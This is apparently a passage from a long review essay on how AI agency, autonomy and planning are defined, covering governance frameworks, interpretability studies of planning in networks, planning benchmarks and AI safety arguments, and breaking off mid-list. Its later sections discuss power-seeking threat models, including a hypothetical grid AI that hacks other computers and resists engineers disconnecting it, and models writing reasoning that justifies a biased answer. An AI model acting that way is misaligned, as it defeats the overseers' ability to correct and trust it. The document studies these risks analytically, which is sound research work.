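In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) want oversight to match the kind of system. They grade AI systems on autonomy (acting without outside direction or control), efficacy (the power to affect the environment), goal complexity, and generality across domains. They adapt the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can do only what is dictated by its principal, the person or group directing it.

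A profile on all four dimensions shows differences that a single score would hide. A Waymo self-driving taxi can kill someone but can only drive, while a language model with tools can work in many domains, and its effect on each depends on its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a regulator who treats them alike will burden some systems unnecessarily and supervise others too little. Their claim that autonomy is central to all seven definitions they compare is less convincing, because Russell and Norvig's definition mentions only perceiving and acting.

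*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades autonomy alone, by the role that the design leaves to the user:

1. As an **operator**, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point.
3. As a **consultant**, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work.
4. As an **approver**, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
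5. As an **observer**, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but nothing else.

Agency here means the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and it is separate from autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may be highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

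The levels are meant to help developers and others decide how much autonomy an agent should have. One possible use is certification. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, which would test it and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it.

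The proposed test first runs the agent without any help, then lets the user do more and more until the agent succeeds often enough. This seems to measure how much help the agent needs, whereas the definition depends on how much the agent is designed to involve the user. For example, an agent that never consults anyone but fails most of its tasks belongs at level 5 by design, yet the test would place it lower because it needs help to succeed. An unreliable agent that runs without supervision could therefore be certified at a reassuringly low level of autonomy.

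Bent wants researchers to be able to compare systems and benchmarks. She counts a system as an agent if it meets her minimum conditions, then grades it on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of its state over time), learning, and autonomy. Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. A standard robot vacuum is intermediate on temporal coherence and autonomy, because it stores a map and can return to its charger by itself. Learning is its weakest dimension, because the vacuum doesn't improve with experience.

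Bent applies this framework inconsistently. She excludes static expert systems partly because they don't learn, but learning isn't one of her minimum conditions. If it were, the vacuum would be excluded too. Her advice that researchers report which dimensions they are studying is still useful, and it doesn't depend on her minimum conditions.

### A coding agent and a proposed ban

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model writes. At the next level, the model chooses between paths in the program. Above that, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and above that, which steps to take and when to stop. In a fully autonomous agent, their highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

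Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs code. The table gives scores for three possible arrangements of it and for a hypothetical version that can't write code.

| Arrangement | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The user edits the plan and takes over some of the work | Level 2 (collaborator) | Fully autonomous |
| The agent asks before each consequential command | Level 4 (approver) | Fully autonomous |
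| The user can only watch the agent or switch it off | Level 5 (observer) | Fully autonomous |
| The agent asks before each consequential step, but can use only fixed tools | Level 4 (approver) | One level below fully autonomous |

Changing the user's role changes an agent's score on only one of the scales, and removing the agent's ability to write code changes its score only on the other. Both scales measure something that matters, but "level 4" and "fully autonomous" can describe the same agent, and readers would get very different impressions of it depending on which label they saw.

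The disagreement matters because Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They reason that risks grow as people give up control, and they see no clear benefit in giving it up completely. They have a good reason to focus on code. If a system can use only functions that developers wrote, the developers can block some dangers in advance, for example by preventing it from contacting third parties. A system that writes its own code may act in ways they didn't foresee.

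A law that banned everything at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale would ban ordinary coding agents, even those that ask permission for every command. It would also ban a program in which a model writes one line of arithmetic and runs it on an isolated computer. But elsewhere they describe the systems they oppose as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude both examples, depending on what counts as a constraint. The scope of the ban therefore depends heavily on which description a lawmaker copies.

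A company could also avoid the threshold without making its product safer. It could give a model a fixed function for transferring money and let the model decide when to use it. This agent would fall one level below the ban but could do far more damage than the arithmetic program. Another company could provide a fixed function that accepts database commands, then argue that the model only supplies inputs and doesn't write code.

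Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but those computers weren't writing their own code, so a threshold based on whether a person can stop a dangerous action would fit the example better.

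### Laws, standards and official guidance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define an agent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The Act's introductory text describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The coding loop easily qualifies as an AI system. A simple thermostat doesn't, because the same text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. XCON is harder to place, since people wrote its rules but the text also counts some inference from encoded knowledge as AI.

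ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terminology, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". Read literally, this includes a thermostat. The standard's definition of autonomy is much stricter and requires that a system be able to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A coding loop that works only on tasks from its user probably has no autonomy by this definition, though it has some under the AI Act.

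Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". By the same rule, a coding loop would become autonomous when its user stopped monitoring it.

Official guidance on AI agents themselves is newer. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents, which it described as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Singapore's framework for governing agentic AI, from the same month, emphasises planning over several steps toward a specified objective. These descriptions suit their purposes reasonably well, since people securing a system need to know what it can affect, and people supervising it need to know how much it does between checks.

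### Relabelled products and borrowed definitions

Loose definitions make it easy for vendors to relabel existing products as agents. The research firm Gartner called this "agent washing" in June 2025, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did so. Mitchell and colleagues found people using "agent" even for systems that answer a single prompt. Willison notes that OpenAI has used the term for both a product that operates a web browser and a library for building tool-using programs.

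Relabelling also makes counts of agents unreliable. Salesforce, a business software company, aimed to deploy one billion agents by the end of 2025, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. But a programmer can split one task among ten calls to a language model and describe the result as ten agents. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, compare this to dividing an ordinary program into subroutines, which doesn't change the program's goals or who is responsible for it.

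Willison's definition wouldn't prevent all of this, because a vendor could add a search tool to a chatbot and call it an agent. But a customer could still use the definition to check a product, by asking which tools it runs, whether the results go back to the model, and when the loop stops.

Benthall and Clark would define agentic AI as a way of delivering software that carries out several connected steps within a company's operations. This excludes a robot that explores the deep sea by itself, which would be strange for a theory of agency, but their purpose is to get companies to test the whole application. They want this because errors compound. A model that is right 90% of the time at each of four steps gets all four right only about 66% of the time, if the errors are independent. The arithmetic is correct, though both work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, so they have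 an interest in promoting such tests.

They also point out that good tests may allow a company to replace its language model with something simpler. Suppose it replaces the model with a small set of rules that processes the same insurance claims equally well. Benthall and Clark could still call the product agentic AI, but under Willison's definition it would no longer be an LLM agent. Both results are reasonable, since a programmer needs to know about the model and the company cares about the claims. But a regulation that applied only to LLM agents would stop covering the product, even though its effects on customers hadn't changed.

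Researchers can also borrow a definition and use only part of it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition for experiments on blame. Participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the system and its user had each caused the losses. The table shows the average ratings.

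| What the AI system chose | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the method | 62 | 82 |
| The method | 80 | 51 |
| The goal and the method | 78 | 48 |

Carro and Lagnado label their experimental conditions low, medium and high agency, but only autonomy varied, as they clearly explain. Someone who saw just the labels could still conclude that people assign more responsibility to systems that are more general or more effective, which the experiment didn't test.

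### How law works with imprecise terms

A defender of working definitions can reply that law has always relied on imprecise terms. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but less clearly to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. People can still follow it most of the time, and a court can decide the difficult cases by considering what the rule is for.

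In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane under a law about stolen motor vehicles. The Court held that people would ordinarily understand "vehicle" in that law to mean something that moves on land, and that they deserved fair warning of what was criminal. Congress later added aircraft to the law, which it could do without a general theory of vehicles.

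"Reasonable" is even less precise, but it works well when a court is judging past conduct. If a company's coding agent deletes a customer's files, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care, for example by limiting the agent's access and keeping backups. It works less well when people need to know in advance exactly what the law allows. Montana once required drivers to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, with no numerical limit for cars in daytime. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who drove 85 miles per hour, because the law was too vague for drivers to know what speed was legal. The legislature then set a limit of 75.

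Developers would need to know what a ban on developing certain agents covered before they started. Courts would have few earlier cases to guide them, and a decision after the fact might come too late to prevent serious harm. But a precise threshold would give companies an incentive to stay just below it.

Lawmakers can combine a threshold with discretion. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company could stay just below that threshold, but the European Commission can still impose the duties after considering other criteria, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. A rule about agents could likewise give developers a simple test and let a regulator add systems that the test misses. The regulator would have to explain why it added a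 particular system, which is easier if the rule states the harm it is meant to prevent.

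## Whether planning can be found inside trained networks

Many interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, say that a network plans if it represents a future state or action and that representation causes what it does now. This working definition concerns how a system arrives at its actions, unlike the formal definition of a planning problem. It also applies to networks that nobody programmed to plan, so researchers can use it to check whether anything in those networks counts as planning.

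### Why the definition needs two tests

To test whether a network represents the future, researchers train a probe to read a future state or action from the network's activations. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many steps ahead, although continuing the sequence takes no planning.

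To test whether the representation affects the network's output, researchers intervene on it. In activation patching, they replace some activations with ones from a run on a different input. In steering, they add a chosen set of numbers to the activations. A change in output isn't enough to show planning, because damaging almost any important part of a network will change its output. The researchers also need evidence that the part they changed represented something in the future, and the new behaviour should suit the future that the changed activations represent.

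### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program similar to AlphaZero, in which a neural network suggests moves and a separate procedure searches through them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability, yet it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It might find good moves by recognising patterns in the position, or by working out what would follow each move.

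Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the experimenters could replace the activations for one square at a time. They took the replacements from a slightly altered position, chosen because the change affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.

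Patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the odds of the correct first move enough that a 50% probability would fall to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, would reduce 50% only to about 37%. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

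They also found a connection that often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero changed one number out of about 1.5 million. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this change was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only for positions that seemed likely to require it. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. *The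 Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override the look-ahead, so that a network plays a move the look-ahead doesn't support.

### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Like finite planning in general, the game is PSPACE-complete. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in search procedure (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

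Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition of planning. A system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

The experimenters trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own route. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Probes given only the board did much worse, which suggests that the original probes were not working out these routes by themselves. When the player was made to stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the extra time to improve its plan.

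For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the next step. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after changes of a similar size in random directions.

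| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's directions | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, so some of the successes probably came from disrupting the network's preference for the short route. But such disruption can't explain most of the effect, especially in layer 3.

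The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, consisting mainly of examples in which the arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route and then switch to a longer one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could produce this switch in a network trained on the same game. Some of the network's activations represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. The connections between them extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route develop.

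These connections also encode how each push changes a box's position. A STRIPS operator for pushing a box describes the same change in its add and delete lists, but the network learned it without anyone specifying it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse without looking for a rhyme until the last word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

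The researchers had trained a second network to separate the model's activations into features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed too, since the original wording, "like a", leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". Changing the features at other tokens had no such effect.

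They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, it described shelves "lined with stories, vibrant and green".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. The experiment shows that this model can plan a rhyme, but not how often language models plan.

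### Mixed results in other language models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a test for planning with exact conditions. A feature must promote a particular future token, and suppressing it early must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and stop the future token from appearing. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, so the model seems to have improvised a rhyme that Claude would have planned.

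The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because the code counts from zero. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting that "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. They labelled some other cases "can't say", for example when the future token had already appeared in the prompt, because a feature for that token might be a trace of the earlier text.

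Hanna and Ameisen also require backward planning, in which the representation leads the model to write a context that suits the planned word. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next. When "an" was correct, the largest model predicted it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always predicted "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

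A critic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same thing happens with "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model has to continue with "is" because only one dog remains. It is much less plausible that the model stores "is 1" as a unit.

The results were weaker on couplets. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas it normally rhymes about 60% of the time. But the model didn't seem to choose the earlier words in the line to set up the new rhyme. While the researchers were steering it toward that rhyme, it was as likely to produce the rhyme after the opening of its original line as after the opening it had written under steering.

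Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached the much more positive conclusion that implicit planning is universal. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme to another by adding the average difference between activations for the two rhymes. When steered toward words ending in "-ight", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". They also took second lines written without steering, removed the final word, and had the model fill it in without showing it the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

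That test shows that the wording made the rhyme more likely, but sound may not always be the reason. "Light", "bright" and "night" are related in meaning as well as in sound, so a line about brightness is more likely to end in "-ight" even if the model has not chosen a rhyme.

The disagreement about couplets depends largely on which token the experimenters change. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it. In the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In ordinary text, probes could not predict a token eight places ahead any better than word frequencies could. But patching the activations at the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B responded strongly only to patching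 at the last word.

Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern. All their models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break. Steering at a last word such as "fright" may only change the model's record of how the first line ended. The model could then use that record to choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line, without having planned it. Maar and colleagues count a response to this kind of steering as evidence of planning, while Ma and Rui say that such a model "conditions on" the earlier word.

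| Study | What the test requires | Result on couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for the planned word at the line break affect the whole line | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, with planned words found in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for the future word changes the words before it and removes the word | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The representation produces the word and a context that suits it | Qwen-3 models seldom prepare for the rhyme |
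| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it | All 23 models plan |
| Ma and Rui | Patching at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B does this |

These results answer the claim that "planning" is an empty term when applied to a network, because networks can fail tests for it. Gemma-2-2B failed one on a couplet that it completed successfully, and Ma and Rui's Llama model failed another even though a probe had suggested it would pass. Researchers who intervened in the same place in the same kinds of model also got similar measurements, even where they described the results differently.

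However, the definition probably covers several mechanisms. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe might find a possible future because the network encodes general facts about its environment, because the network is working out consequences at that moment, or because the probe itself has learned to reconstruct the answer. More than one of these can be true. An intervention can show that the network uses the information, but not necessarily how the network obtained it.

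Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming is also much simpler than searching for a route through a maze. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions used different circuits, and Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan for one task at a time. That a model plans its rhymes is therefore weak evidence that it can plan a long sequence of actions, and even weaker evidence that it does so in secret.

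### What a general agent must contain

An experiment on one network can't establish what other networks must contain, but Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a more general result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does.

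For example, suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. The agent will pull the lever ten times, and the observer lets it choose one of two goals, either that the gate opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent's first move reveals its choice. When k is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of about 65%, so a competent agent chooses it. When k is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of about 62%, so the agent switches. From this switch, the observer can infer that the gate opens about seven times in ten. A single pull would reveal only whether the probability is above or below one half, while 100 pulls would give a more precise estimate than ten.

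The theorem assumes that the environment follows fixed probabilities and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The original version also assumed that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes those two assumptions and shows that the theorem also holds for less general agents.

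The theorem still assumes a high level of competence. A coding loop that handles some programming tasks well and fails unpredictably on others may not be close enough to optimal for the theorem to imply much about it.

Even a perfectly competent agent need not plan. Suppose an engineer did all the planning in advance and compiled a table of the best action for every goal and every situation. A program that looked up its actions in this table would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could recover the 70% from its choices, but the program would never evaluate a future state.

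Richens and colleagues note that the world model must be encoded in a network's activations, because those activations determine the agent's choices. This is a reason to look for such models, but the information could take a form that no simple probe can read. The theorem also doesn't show what goal the agent would pursue if nobody gave it one.

### Planning problems with disguised names

Some critics argue that language models can't even produce correct plans reliably. The best known is Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. PlanBench, a set of tests he developed with Karthik Valmeekam and others, gives models problems such as rearranging blocks and uses a program to check their plans. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, renames picking up a block "attack" and putting it down "succumb". The rules stay the same, so the new names make no difference to a conventional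 planner.

In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary block problems and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. Kambhampati took this as evidence that models were retrieving something similar to text they had seen. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

Kambhampati also argues on theoretical grounds that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is (quoted by Maar and colleagues). He is right that a fixed amount of computation can't solve every planning problem. But the chess network can do some useful look-ahead in a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning can also use more computation on a harder problem, because every extra token requires another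 pass.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported serious limits even for such models. They tested them on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing problem. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

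Alex Lawsen replied that the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out, but that models could still write a short program that printed the moves. He also noted that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so the models had been marked down for not solving them. This objection is decisive for those puzzles, but the length of the Tower of Hanoi solutions explains only part of the result, because accuracy was already falling at sizes where a full answer would have fitted.

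The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a short, well-known procedure generates every move. A model may solve the puzzle without ever looking ahead, and if it goes wrong after a hundred moves, it has failed to carry out the procedure.

More recent models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four PlanBench datasets, two of them disguised. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the problems without help, with little variation between datasets. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and was much less consistent.

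*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on eight domains from a 2023 planning competition with the names disguised. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names but none with disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the domains from its training despite the disguise. In the four it didn't recognise, it solved only 4 fewer problems in one domain and 1 fewer in each of the others than it had with ordinary names. It needed considerably more reasoning across the disguised tasks. Some of the models' plans in these tests had more than 200 steps.

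Success on a disguised problem doesn't always rule out recall, because a model may work out what the disguised names mean. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of problems under one disguise. When the researchers asked it to translate the names back into ordinary ones, it recovered most of their meanings and solved 98%. They also devised a more effective disguise that sharply reduced the scores of two other reasoning models, especially on block problems, so familiar names still help some models a great deal.

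Gemini's results on the domains it didn't recognise are better evidence that a model can work from the stated rules. They count against the claim that language models only retrieve plans, but they don't show that the model compares possible futures. It might have recalled a general method and applied it to unfamiliar names. For block problems, one such method is to put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This solves the Sussman anomaly in three moves and always works, though it sometimes takes more moves than necessary.

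*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses a task that excludes such shortcuts. Several paths of equal length leave a starting point, and the model has to choose the first step toward a target at the end of one of them. The paths look alike from the starting point, so a model that answers immediately can choose reliably only if it traces a path internally. Lengthening the paths makes the task harder.

A model that reasons in writing can write out the paths instead, but the written steps may not produce its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and others in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. An experimenter can check for this by changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes. The same check would help show whether a coding loop's list of steps guides its edits.

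## Whether safety concerns depend on a definition of agency

The sceptical argument is that the safety concerns fail because nobody has defined agency. This follows only if the concerns need the word and nothing else could replace it. Some concerns hardly use it, such as the worry that a coding agent will delete somebody's files. The concern that relies on it most is that highly capable systems with the wrong goals would try to take power from people, and its main proponents have explained what they mean by an agent.

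### What the arguments mean by an agent

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished what designers select a system to do well from any goals the system itself has. Evolution gave insects the instincts to maintain complex societies, but no insect has the goal of maintaining one. Similarly, a program might trade shares very well without any understanding of how its trades affect the economy.

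Ngo thought that existing theories didn't explain what it takes for a system to have goals of its own. Practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Dennett's intentional stance works only for observers who already know which goals a system is likely to have, and nobody knows this about a very large neural network. He therefore listed six traits, each a matter of degree:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
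- **Planning:** it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices take account of distant and long-term effects.
- **Coherence:** its parts all work toward the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it changes its plans as circumstances change.

Ngo called this a starting point and did not claim it was precise. A calculator probably has none of the traits, while a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic is slightly consequentialist.

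The traits matter because of what safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued existence help with so many goals that systems with very different goals might all seek them. Ngo thought this was a danger only if a system's goals were large enough to benefit from such things and the system pursued those goals even when that led to extreme outcomes. A system could have all six traits and still be harmless, for example if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

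In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the dangerous kind of system by three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or military strategy. It does agentic planning, which means it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, which means its model is accurate enough to predict what would happen if it gained or lost power over people.

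AlphaZero counts as an agentic planner on this definition, but a thermostat does not. AlphaGo has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. The coding loop is harder to classify. A language model may be able to explain what would happen if it got more computing power, but Carlsmith requires a system to use such knowledge when it plans. The system can use any algorithm, as long as people can predict it correctly by supposing that it chooses actions for their consequences.

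His example of a power grid shows how agency can make a flawed system more dangerous. An AI system is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but engineers can find the flaw and fix it. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply its favoured town, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it. Radioactive contamination is also hard to clean up, but it doesn't change how it spreads in response to the cleanup.

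### The coherence arguments

Another argument is that advanced systems will tend to become agents whether or not anyone wants them to. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple. A trader can sell it a cherry, then a banana, then the original apple, leaving it three pennies poorer.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences, chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function. Some safety researchers concluded that capable systems would avoid obvious losses, such as those from trading in circles, and would therefore behave like utility maximisers, and so would pursue goals.

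Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the last step doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. His first premise holds even for a rock rolling down a hill, and it implies that a robot that only twitches is perfectly coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour.

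Shah's point refutes the view that coherence alone makes a system dangerous. The *Comment* calls it technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also argues against Shah, though the claim in its title is more modest than the original argument. A system that notices its preferences leave it worse off has a reason to change them. This creates pressure toward coherence but doesn't determine where the system ends up.

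Grace herself raised a difficulty for this view in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to like them equally. Grace considers the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. They are slightly better by one measure, because a trader who keeps swapping fruit with the system can now charge for only two exchanges in each round instead of three, though the trader can still repeat the rounds forever.

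Training gives a better reason to expect goal-directed systems. If developers reward a coding loop only when a test passes, a version that keeps making and undoing the same edit gets no reward, so training tends to eliminate that behaviour. It would eliminate a preference for twitching in the same way. The argument now depends mainly on the premise that companies train their systems by rewarding results, which one can check without any theorem about preferences.

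### One argument in two senses

The most serious objection is that "agent" changes its meaning partway through the argument. Grace points out that companies may want systems that are goal-directed in one sense, while only systems that are goal-directed in another sense would try to control everything. She imagines a spectrum from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. No physical system can do enough computation to maximise utility exactly, so every real system, including a person, falls short of that extreme.

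One of her examples is a household robot controlled by a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". With well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy the house. But it would have no tendency to find strange new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more coherent. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents.

*Philosophy*, a short comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes people who present AI safety for alternating between a thin sense of agency, such as being able to model the world and carry out plans, and a richer one. In the richer sense, an agent can act on many kinds of things, including other agents, and adjust its actions in light of its goals as it goes along. The comment argues that the thin sense doesn't support safety concerns well. It also questions whether the word "agency" is useful in discussions with philosophers,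 who associate it with many things that are irrelevant to AI safety.

To see whether the objection works, we can take a typical version of the argument:

1. Companies will build highly capable AI agents.
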